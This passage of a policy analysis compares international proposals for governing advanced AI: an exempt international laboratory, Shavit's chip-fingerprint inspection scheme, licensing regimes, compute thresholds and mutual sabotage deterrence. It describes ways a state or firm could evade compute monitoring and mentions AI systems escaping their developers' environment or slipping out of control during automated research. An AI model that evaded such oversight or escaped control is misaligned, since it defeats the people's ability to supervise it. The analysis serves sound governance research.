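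Researchers at MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The site would have no internet connection and be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. Its first products would be scientific results, for example in medicine, which every member state would receive. The treaty itself promises to share benefits but does not specify what they would be.

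The exemption fits badly with the reason for the cap. If nobody knows how to control AI above a certain level, neither does an international laboratory, and its international status and security would not make an accident less deadly. Yudkowsky had rejected any exception for governments for similar reasons. An exemption may also make states less willing to accept the ban, because they will more readily give up something too dangerous for everyone than something a favored group may continue.

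Hausenloy and colleagues reply, in effect, that the danger comes largely from competition, which rewards companies for neglecting safety, and that a laboratory without rivals could wait. This answers the worry about haste well, but not the worry about accidents, because resolving that would take a proof of safety that, by Miotti's own account, nobody knows how to give. If MAGIC kept to its rule, it would stay near the level of GPT-4 and the exemption would hardly matter. The risk is that its member governments, having paid for the world's only such laboratory, would press it to go beyond that level.

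The MAGIC paper acknowledges other weaknesses. A single institution might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups, so the paper would allow a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though this would be less secure. MAGIC's discoveries could also be dangerous. A technique that lets a small model do the work of a large one would make the largest models stronger if it leaked, so MAGIC would have to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

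The treaty does not mention MAGIC, but it does task the future agency with researching highly powerful AI systems. It does not specify whether the agency could exceed the threshold to do so.

### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

Before Miotti and Wasil wrote their treaty, Shavit, then at Harvard, had published a much fuller account of inspection in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (March 2023). *Taking control* cites it for methods of monitoring. Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to prove that an owner of AI chips had not carried out a forbidden training run, without learning the owner's trade secrets.

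The chips would keep the records. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work and copy the part of the model then in memory. It would turn the copy into a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original, and store the hash where the owner could not alter it. The timing would have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy.

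Inspectors could learn nothing about a training run from its fingerprint alone, so the owner would also keep a transcript of each run, containing its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. The owner would have to produce the matching transcript for every fingerprint. Repeating the training described in a true transcript should give the same fingerprint, and Shavit thought it plausible, though still unproved, that inspectors could reliably detect a false transcript. They could then use the transcript to determine the size of the run and check it against the treaty.

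Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips in person, either at the data center or at a neutral site. They would compare each serial number with the list, read the stored fingerprints and look for damage. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can usually defeat its security, but doing so tends to leave marks.

The size of the sample follows from a short formula, given here for the case in which inspectors look for runs that lasted as long as the interval between inspections:

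s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Here, s is the number of chips to inspect, p is the inspectors' target chance of detection, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the forbidden run.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is 10^24 FLOP. Fingerprints from the first 10^24 operations don't prove a violation, because the company might have stopped there, so the calculation covers the next 10^24 operations. Completing those in 30 days takes 386 chips running at full speed, or 0.39% of the total. Each of these chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint in that time. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds such a fingerprint, q, is therefore about 0.0037, and inspectors have to examine about 630 chips that month for a 90% chance of catching the run.

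Shavit imagined a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. A limit ten times lower would require ten times as many inspectors, so Miotti and Wasil's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300, still a small organisation by the standards of the AI industry.

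This scheme requires a complete list of chips. Inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on the list, so an owner could train a forbidden model on unlisted chips and pass every inspection. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track each chip from the factory onward. The list also has to be international, or at least national, because a government could spread one run over many companies, each contributing so few chips that a sample from any one of them would probably miss the run. The methods for verifying chip use in later studies, from 2025 and 2026, also require a count of chips.

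Shavit acknowledged gaps in the scheme. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. Inspectors could not reliably detect a training run small enough to use only those chips. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware had no straightforward way to distinguish this from training. Until somebody solved that problem, Shavit would exempt a fraction of the chips and press owners to reduce it over time. The exemption is probably the scheme's most serious weakness, because a cheat would naturally use the exempt chips.

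### Miotti's position in 2026

By June 2026, Miotti no longer proposed a FLOP threshold. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence itself, with no exemption for any laboratory. The United States would ban it at home and work with other countries on an agreement with verification. If anyone outside this group of countries tried to build superintelligence, the members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services, but Miotti does not mention airstrikes.

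Miotti still relies on hardware to enforce the ban, because so few firms can make advanced chips and the largest data centers use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists had recently used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, which is his main reason for urgency. In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

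Some readers commenting on the June article on the website of Persuasion, the magazine that published it, thought monitoring was already hopeless. One argued that superintelligence might need no more hardware than existing language models, so outsiders couldn't tell what researchers were making. Others asked how to distinguish superintelligence from ordinary AI, and who would have the authority to decide.

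The harder question for Miotti is where to draw the line. A ban on attempts to build superintelligence covers what he fears, and it has no number that can go out of date as 10^24 FLOP did. But while an inspector can calculate whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, neither a calculation nor satellite images of a data center would show whether the run was an attempt at superintelligence. The 2023 treaty had both kinds of ban, and officials could have enforced only the compute threshold.

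### Rules on use, with chips in support

No article of the 2023 treaty limits how many chips a state may make, buy or hold. Miotti and Wasil require states to report their hardware "in order to monitor that it is not being used" for forbidden AI. *Taking control* refers to "a cap on the hardware", but both of its limits apply to the computation used in training. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a directory of chips and closer monitoring of the supply chain to supplement the moratorium and make it last. Their export controls would restrict access to chips only for states that stayed outside the agreement or broke it.

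Yudkowsky's plan is the partial exception. Tracking chip sales would support his ceiling on training, but closing every large cluster is itself a limit on hardware, and it would stop inference at those sites as well as training.

Because the treaty does not restrict chips, owners can keep using them for permitted models, but the breakout time is very short. A state may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it could lawfully spend those six months buying chips. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass 10^24 FLOP within hours of leaving and 10^26 within a month. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the same state would have to rebuild its clusters before it could start, which would give other governments some time to notice.

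## 2023 to 2025: licences for large training runs, with control of chips behind them

Miotti and Wasil's treaty lets developers continue training runs that fall between its two thresholds if they can show that they follow safeguards. The licensing proposals of 2023 to 2025 extend that arrangement to the largest training runs. A developer needs permission for any run above a certain size, and a regulator may grant it, grant it with conditions, or refuse it.

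Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a company wants to run 20,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the run would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the threshold within 15 days, so the company has to apply for a licence before it starts. The application describes what the company expects the model to be able to do, what could go wrong, how it will protect the model from theft and which tests it will run. If the regulator approves, training begins, and evaluators test unfinished versions of the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The regulator can halt the run if a test goes badly, and at the end it decides whether the company may release the model.

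### An international authority, or certified governments

In May 2023, eight weeks after Yudkowsky called for a ban, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed milder controls. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority like the IAEA to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a project met safety standards and restrict deployment. The proposal gave no number for the threshold and did not specify what finding would stop a project. It opposed requiring licences or audits for models below a "significant capability threshold", which would have exempted every AI system of the time, including OpenAI's own.

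OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" argued that tracking computing and energy use would make an international authority for superintelligence workable. It opposed trying to stop superintelligence, partly because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime". But an authority that can refuse permission also has to find the projects that never asked for it, so it needs much of the same surveillance. Licensing does have the advantage that a company expecting a licence has a reason to come forward, whereas under a ban nobody does.

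Three months later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the international body certify governments instead of companies. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit each country's AI rules and how well its regulator enforced them. They took the idea from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines but cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China and the European Union have related rules. An airline that wants to fly to the biggest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

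For AI, the penalty would be loss of trade. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law before the IAIO would certify it. Governments often hope others will bear the cost of sanctions, but under this rule a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims.

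The export ban looks easier to enforce than the import ban, because customs officers can recognise a crate of chips but can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with uncertified AI. As ordinary businesses adopt AI, the import ban would also come to cover most of what a country sells, so governments would probably hesitate to impose it.

Under this plan national regulators deal with the companies, which should help keep trade secrets within each country. Trager and colleagues note that some states are thought to have learned nuclear secrets through the IAEA. The IAIO could monitor companies directly in countries that lack the staff to do it. The plan excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because military agreements would take longer to negotiate. This leaves a loophole, since a government could have its defence ministry carry out a training run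 that its regulator would refuse.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Trager and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same as in Miotti and Wasil's ban. Developers would need a licence for training runs above it, and companies that rent out computing could turn away anyone without one.

### Access to chips as the reward for membership

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a group of states in which access to chips would be the main reason to join. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, and keep other states from undercutting them. The United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so they could withhold chips from states that stayed out and from members they expelled. Cullen O'Keefe, formerly of OpenAI, took the title from "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's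 1953 speech on the promise and danger of nuclear energy.

O'Keefe gives no figure in FLOP. National regulators would follow common standards and test models for dangerous abilities before deployment. The agreement would leave models without such abilities to national policy. For the rest, the regulator would decide whether the company could deploy them and with what safeguards. Those tests come late, because a model too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous to keep on a server that thieves can reach.

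To attract poorer countries, O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to models, chips for inference, help adapting models to local needs, or cash. He warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave. That is a good reason to offer access to models over the internet before offering a data centre, since the provider can cut off access but can't take back a data centre.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, worked out a fuller design two months later in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He starts with national rules that apply above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which an American executive order then required developers to report their training runs. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few of the largest systems, while Miotti and Wasil expected theirs to fall. The threshold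 should rise with the largest models if the danger lies in being the first to build something new, but it has to fall if the danger lies in a particular ability, because better algorithms let developers reach that ability with less compute.

Belfield's national rules would become stricter in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. They would have to protect their models against criminals at first, and later against foreign intelligence agencies. In 2024 none of the companies met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Owners of large data centers would file anonymised reports on use, which auditors would check. Regulators could refuse to let a company release a model that failed independent tests. A company that rejected these rules would not be allowed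 to accumulate large numbers of chips.

Belfield puts an International AI Agency above the national regulators. Like the IAEA, it would set standards, check compliance and spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the AI safety institutes, the government bodies for testing advanced models that Britain, the United States and others began to set up in 2023. The agency would first compare companies' promises with what they had published and what independent auditors had found. It would then begin remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors to data centers. The IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections.

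The Secure Chips Agreement would give this agency its leverage. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement could work with very few members, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also leave most trade in electronics alone, since Belfield estimates that the chips concerned are fewer than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. He would build it in four steps:

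1. Manufacturers give each chip a unique identifier, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each company in the supply chain answers for its chips until the next one takes them over, and auditors make random checks from the factory to the data center.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips. A chip might reveal its location by how quickly it answers a coded message, refuse to join a large cluster, or stop working unless it regularly receives a fresh electronic certificate.
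4. Members withhold the best chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

A location check of this kind needs no satellite receiver. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a chip were 5,000 km farther away than its owner declared, its reply would arrive about 50 milliseconds late. Although the owner could delay the reply further, they couldn't speed up the signal to hide the extra distance.

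### A state that joins and a state that refuses

Suppose a country with no large AI companies wants a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It passes a law requiring approval for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, appoints a regulator and accepts monitoring by the international agency. Once the agency finds the country compliant, exporters may ship the chips, entering each one in the registry. A local developer then plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy the whole site for 87 days at 40% utilisation. The developer submits a risk assessment, and the regulator approves the run, asks for better security or refuses. If the developer trains the model without approval, the usage reports should show a busy data center with no approved run.

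Two years later the government changes, and the regulator starts to approve everything. The agency withdraws its finding, and exporters cancel the next delivery. But the country still has its 100,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP every 29 days. Expulsion cuts off new chips but doesn't affect the old ones, unless the old ones need certificates that the other members can withhold. Belfield presents the certificates as a defence against smuggling. They would be at least as useful against a member that defects, though few governments would want to build an AI industry that foreigners could switch off.

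A second country refuses to join. It already owns 10,000 H100-equivalents, and exporters will not sell it large numbers of new ones. It can still pass 10^26 FLOP, but it needs 290 days instead of 29. Belfield replies that nobody can stockpile advanced chips for long, because new generations quickly make them uncompetitive. He thought the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would take the second country's chips about 1,600 years. So a country that refused to join could not keep up with the largest training runs. But it would still have crossed the licensing threshold without a licence, and if a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is dangerous, the existence of larger models elsewhere does not make it safer.

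The country could also smuggle chips, make its own, look for methods that need less computing, or rent chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access through cloud companies as "a path of least resistance" for customers who can't buy chips. A bill in the US Congress would bring some of that access under export controls. Belfield's national rules would require cloud companies to report large foreign jobs. That should expose a single big rental, but it might miss one split among many providers and front companies.

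### Licences for data centers, and a conditional pause

In October 2024, Miotti's campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In that time, governments would build institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and scientists would then work toward powerful AI that humans can control. ControlAI's undated brief for policymakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, sets out a licensing system in more detail. The safety institutes would become national regulators and issue three kinds of licence.

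Developers would need a training licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and their application would have to include a procedure for shutting the system down. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable. Cloud companies and data centers would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers.

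A site with 100 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator would know about a data center long before it could be used on its own to break the rule. A developer could still try to split a run across many unlicensed sites, which could finish it within a year with about 800 H100s in total.

ControlAI also wants to ban AI systems that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, improve other AI systems, or escape from the environment in which their developers run them. Like the 2023 treaty's ban on superintelligence, these bans would cover models below the FLOP threshold, but they would be harder to enforce than the threshold itself. A safety board could order a shutdown, and the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and prosecute developers.

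Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* in March 2025. It would let the safety institutes set and revise the threshold. The institutes would test each model above the threshold during training, with access to its inner workings, and could require the developer to make a formal case that the risks were acceptable. If they found the risk of misuse or loss of control unacceptable, the member states would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory such as MAGIC. It would work only if both the United States and China joined.

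Scholefield and colleagues don't say what happens when an institute is unsure whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, which may be the usual case. They write that the institutes should be convinced that it doesn't, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. The British institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A worrying result doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, because a model that answers hard questions about biology cannot necessarily help an amateur make a weapon. In these uncertain cases, development would stop if developers had to prove safety, as Miotti and Wasil wanted, but would mostly go ahead if institutes had to prove danger.

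### Finding the developers who never apply

A regulator that relies on licence applications learns only about developers who apply. With a chip registry, it also knows where to look for others. If the registry shows 20,000 H100-equivalents at the site of a company that has never applied for a licence, an inspector can ask whether the company is training models on them or only running inference.

The proposals differ widely in how far they provide for this:

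| Proposal | Threshold | Who decides | What can stop a project | Role of chips and trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Capability or computing, no figure | International authority | Not specified | Tracking of computing and energy, no details |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | National regulators in certified countries | A regulator's finding that a developer broke the standards | Trade bans against uncertified countries; registry for later study |
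| O'Keefe, 2024 | Dangerous abilities, no figure | National regulators under common standards | Test results before deployment | No chips for outsiders; monitoring of large computing providers |
| Belfield, 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, rising | National regulators, checked by an international agency | Inadequate risk assessment, failure to notify, or failed tests | Full registry with audits; no large exports to non-compliant states |
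| ControlAI, undated | 10^25 FLOP | National regulators | Forbidden abilities or an order from the safety board | Licences and hardware tracking above 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Set by safety institutes | Safety institutes | A finding of unacceptable risk | Reports of chip sales and purchases; inspections |

Only Belfield describes a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction. ControlAI's licence would produce a good list of data centers, but a firm hiding a training run might also not apply for the compute licence. ControlAI does not explain how the regulator would find such a firm, although records of chip sales would be the obvious way. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires reports of sales and purchases, which officials could compare with customs records, satellite images and electricity use. It postpones the use of tracking devices on chips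 because they need more research.

Trager and colleagues recommend only that governments explore a registry of who owns AI chips. O'Keefe assumes that monitoring the largest computing providers will identify the developers who matter. That assumption is plausible while developers rent from a few American companies, but less so for a government that builds its own data center. OpenAI's leaders assume even more, since they say tracking makes their plan practical but do not say who would do it.

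Even Belfield's registry, like the list in Shavit's scheme, would miss older chips that their owners did not declare. It would also miss chips made outside the agreement.

### Training computation as a proxy for danger

A FLOP threshold is based on how much arithmetic went into a model, which critics say is not what makes a model dangerous. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay published in April 2024, called such thresholds a poor tool for policymakers. That September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

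An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a more specific objection. Developers now combine several models with other software, so a system's abilities depend on that software and the computing used to run the system, as well as on training. Two companies could start with the same model, and one could end up with a much more dangerous product. The analysis recommends regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI instead of individual models.

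Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that training FLOP is a rough measure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and needs regular updating. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a threshold is the best available way to keep the burden of regulation small, because it spares everyone except the few developers with enormous training runs. Belfield adds that regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. FLOP is one of the few things they can estimate before the run begins.

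These replies work well for models above the threshold. If one of those models is harmless, evaluators can find that out, and the developer has lost some time and money. But a dangerous model below the threshold gets no further test that could correct the mistake. This may be why most international proposals set the threshold lower than national laws do. The campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25 FLOP. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would set it at 10^23 FLOP, allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above that, and forbid even that laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A low threshold misses fewer dangerous models, but it also means more licence applications and weakens the argument that licensing affects only a handful of very rich companies.

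Other measures have their own problems. Regulators could count a model's parameters, but that number rises with training FLOP and is harder to monitor. There is no standard way to measure the quality of training data. PauseAI includes a model's expected abilities in its own threshold but concedes that they are hard to predict.

Chip registration could help answer the Carnegie Endowment's objection. A company's total stock of chips shows roughly how much computing it has for inference as well as training. A rule that applied once this stock reached a certain size would cover a company that got dangerous abilities by running a modest model for a very long time. It would also cover cloud companies that only rent out their chips, so it would work better as a reason to inspect companies than as a limit on them. ControlAI's compute licence comes close to this, although ControlAI intends it mainly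 to prevent unlicensed training.

### Regulators and the governments above them

A licensing system needs a regulator that is willing to refuse licences, and most of these proposals leave that decision to national bodies. ControlAI wants these bodies to be independent. In China, where the Communist Party stands above every agency, a regulator could not be independent of the leadership. Local officials would also have reason to protect a successful AI company, because it brings their city investment and prestige. After Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors.

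O'Keefe expects even democratic governments to be tempted to go easy on their leading companies for the sake of national security, and to be harder still to regulate when they develop the AI themselves. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a related weakness. Safety institutes may get the closest access only to models from their own country, so the American institute would assess American models and the other institutes would have to trust its findings.

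Proposals usually address the risk of a captured national regulator by having foreigners check its work. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine how well a government enforced its rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. O'Keefe adds inspections by international experts, reviews by other member states, and intelligence. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centers directly, so a captured regulator could not hide everything. China already accepts IAEA inspectors at some civilian nuclear sites, where they deal with agencies that belong to party-led ministries. This suggests a treaty should ask China for access and competent staff rather than require an independent regulator.

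These checks would help most against a company or a city that deceived its own government. If the national leadership decided to break the agreement, inspectors could only report it, and the other members would have to rely on withholding chips and trade.

### A club of chip suppliers

An agreement to withhold chips may look like a cartel to the countries outside it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. The United States tried something similar in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned of serious harm to second-tier countries that had based their AI plans on imported chips, such as India, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest location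 for data centers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

Licensing raises the same worry within countries. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power and leave society less able to defend itself. Belfield would answer that the largest training runs already cost too much for universities, start-ups and open-source groups. That is true, but a licence could further protect the remaining companies from competition, particularly if a newcomer needed the regulator's approval to buy chips.

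Belfield admits that the Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could seem to divide the world unfairly, and that China might see it as hostile. He replies that American export controls already deny China advanced chips, and his agreement would at least offer a way to get them back. O'Keefe would open membership to most states that accept the rules and let poorer members help design the benefits. Trager and colleagues would give countries without advanced AI seats on the IAIO's board.

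Open membership is the better answer, provided that access to chips really depends on the rules. Belfield's own plan makes that doubtful. He thinks the International AI Agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project with their leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter program. The same governments would control the supply of chips, set the conditions for buying them and own the most powerful AI. A country that met every condition would still have reason to doubt that it would ever be allowed to compete.

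Belfield's reply to China is also somewhat weaker now. He wrote in 2024 that the export controls had such strong bipartisan American support that they would last for the foreseeable future. By February 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the United States had decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100. China has less reason to accept inspections in return for chips if it can buy good chips without being inspected.

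The reward works best on countries that must import their chips, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. It works less well on China, which is trying to build its own chip industry. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold the chips and machines that American companies need, but Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies depend on it for their defence. The threat of losing chips is therefore weakest against the United States and China, the two countries whose participation the Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires.

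## March 2025: deterrence by sabotage in place of an agreed cap

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China have another way to restrain each other, because each could sabotage the other's most advanced AI project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They named the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still hit back. Under MAIM, a government that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. MAIM does not depend on a treaty and sets no limit measured in chips or FLOP.

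### Why a government would hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if only one country had superintelligence, its government could soon build weapons that overwhelm all its rivals, perhaps including a missile defence good enough to make their nuclear arsenals useless. If the government lost control of the system instead, the rivals would still be in danger, so they have reason to stop the project either way. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure them, because nobody could hold the country to it.

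*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why a lead of a few months in AI might be worth a war, when the same lead in most technologies is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive advance to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research and development for the next generation of AIs. Such a project would work at machine speed, so it could turn a small lead into an enormous one. A developer would also be especially likely to lose control during the recursion, since people would barely be supervising the work.

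The next two steps in the argument are that rivals can detect an advanced AI project and that they can disrupt it. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too big and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies also have poor security, so a capable intelligence agency can get their information. The same weaknesses make sabotage possible. Rivals could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years, because the supply chain is so fragile.

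If all this is right, and governments know it, nobody will make a bid for dominance, because it would provoke an attack and fail. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff can take hold "without lengthy treaty negotiations", because governments only have to recognise the position they are in. They see it as the natural result of competition over AI and also recommend that governments preserve it.

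Under MAD, the nuclear model, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, gives a reason why the threat has to come early. In its model, the country that loses a race to human-level AI has no credible second strike, because the winner dominates it in every field.

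### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. Governments would start with espionage and with covert sabotage that slows a project or spoils its results. Open cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a last resort. The top rung is wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that starts with the milder steps shows that it is serious and gives its rival a chance to back down before it does anything drastic.

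Threats of sabotage could easily go wrong, so "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends precautions. Governments should tell one another which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They should build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They also need to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary use, or they might attack a site that only runs a consumer chatbot. AI-assisted inspections could eventually make this easier.

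One counterintuitive recommendation is that governments should not protect their AI projects too well. If a data center is going to be deep underground and immune to cyberattack, rivals might attack it during construction, because their milder options would not work later. For the same reason, Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest of the five security levels for AI companies. This conflicts with Belfield's licensing plan, which would eventually require companies to keep foreign intelligence agencies out. A company that leaves itself open to foreign spies may also find it harder to stop criminals from stealing its models.

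### Two reasons to keep track of computing

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The other two are competitiveness, which includes building more chip factories in the United States, and nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

For deterrence, governments watch large data centers to learn whether a rival is running an intelligence recursion, and they treat the number of chips only as a clue. Nonproliferation involves tracking the chips themselves. Exporters would need to know who is buying, inspectors would check that the buyer still had the chips, and the chips could be used to confirm their location.

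This tracking resembles Belfield's registry, but its purpose is to stop smuggling, whereas Belfield would use his registry to deny chips to any state that refused international safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no agreed limit on how many chips either great power can hold, so the United States could own ten million AI chips, all properly recorded, without breaking any rule in the strategy.

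### MAIM and a negotiated chip cap

A treaty that capped each country's H100-equivalents would differ from MAIM on five points.

| | MAIM | Negotiated chip cap |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody has to sign, though inspections would need some cooperation | Both governments must agree on a number |
| What rivals must observe | What the AIs in large data centers are doing | How many chips exist and how fast they are, including hidden ones |
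| When a breach is clear | When a government judges that AI research has become fully automated | When the count exceeds the ceiling |
| Breakout time | The time it takes to put existing chips to a new use, plus any delay from sabotage | The time it takes to buy or make the extra chips |
| Risk of war | The threat of attack is what holds the system together | Depends on the penalty for a breach, which may also be force |

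MAIM's advantage over an agreed cap is that governments would not have to settle how large a stock each may keep, which would be hard while the United States has the lead and China wants to catch up. But they would still have to believe the threat of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM works only if the main governments already accept the reasoning behind it. Each has to think that its rivals consider advanced AI dangerous enough, or valuable enough, to justify an attack.

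The chip cap does better on the next three points, provided inspectors can find the chips. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that treating AI as a weapon governments can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the rivalry is between industries. That is a good reason to doubt that a chip count measures military strength, but the count would still show roughly how fast a rival could advance.

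### A state that doubles its chips

Suppose the United States and China each have one million H100-equivalents, and one of them buys another million for a national cloud service but starts no forbidden project.

Under a cap of one million chips each, the purchase would be a breach whatever the chips were for. Inspectors could notice it when the first extra chips arrived, months before the last, without needing to know what the chips were computing. The government would have to stop buying, get rid of the surplus or negotiate a higher cap. But the country would lose a useful cloud service that threatened nobody.

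Under MAIM, the purchase breaks no rule, but it leaves the rival less time to respond to a later threat. If a dangerous project included a training run of 10^27 FLOP, one million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would finish it in 29 days, and two million in about two weeks. If the rival needs three weeks to detect such a run, confirm it and decide what to do, it would have had eight days to spare before the purchase, but after it the run would finish before the rival could act. The rival can accept that risk, double its own stock, ask for inspections, or threaten sabotage before anybody has done anything wrong.

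Jason Ross Arnold gives an example like this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. American agencies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Officials in Washington start their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

Conversely, a state could stay within its cap of one million H100-equivalents and devote all of them to fully automated AI research. MAIM is meant to deter such research, but the cap would allow it.

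### Where the red line lies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), object that AI development has no moment that everyone can recognise, as they could a nuclear attack. A country could advance in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. Delaney later suggested that the United States could do this by slowly adding computing capacity and making each training run a little larger than the last.

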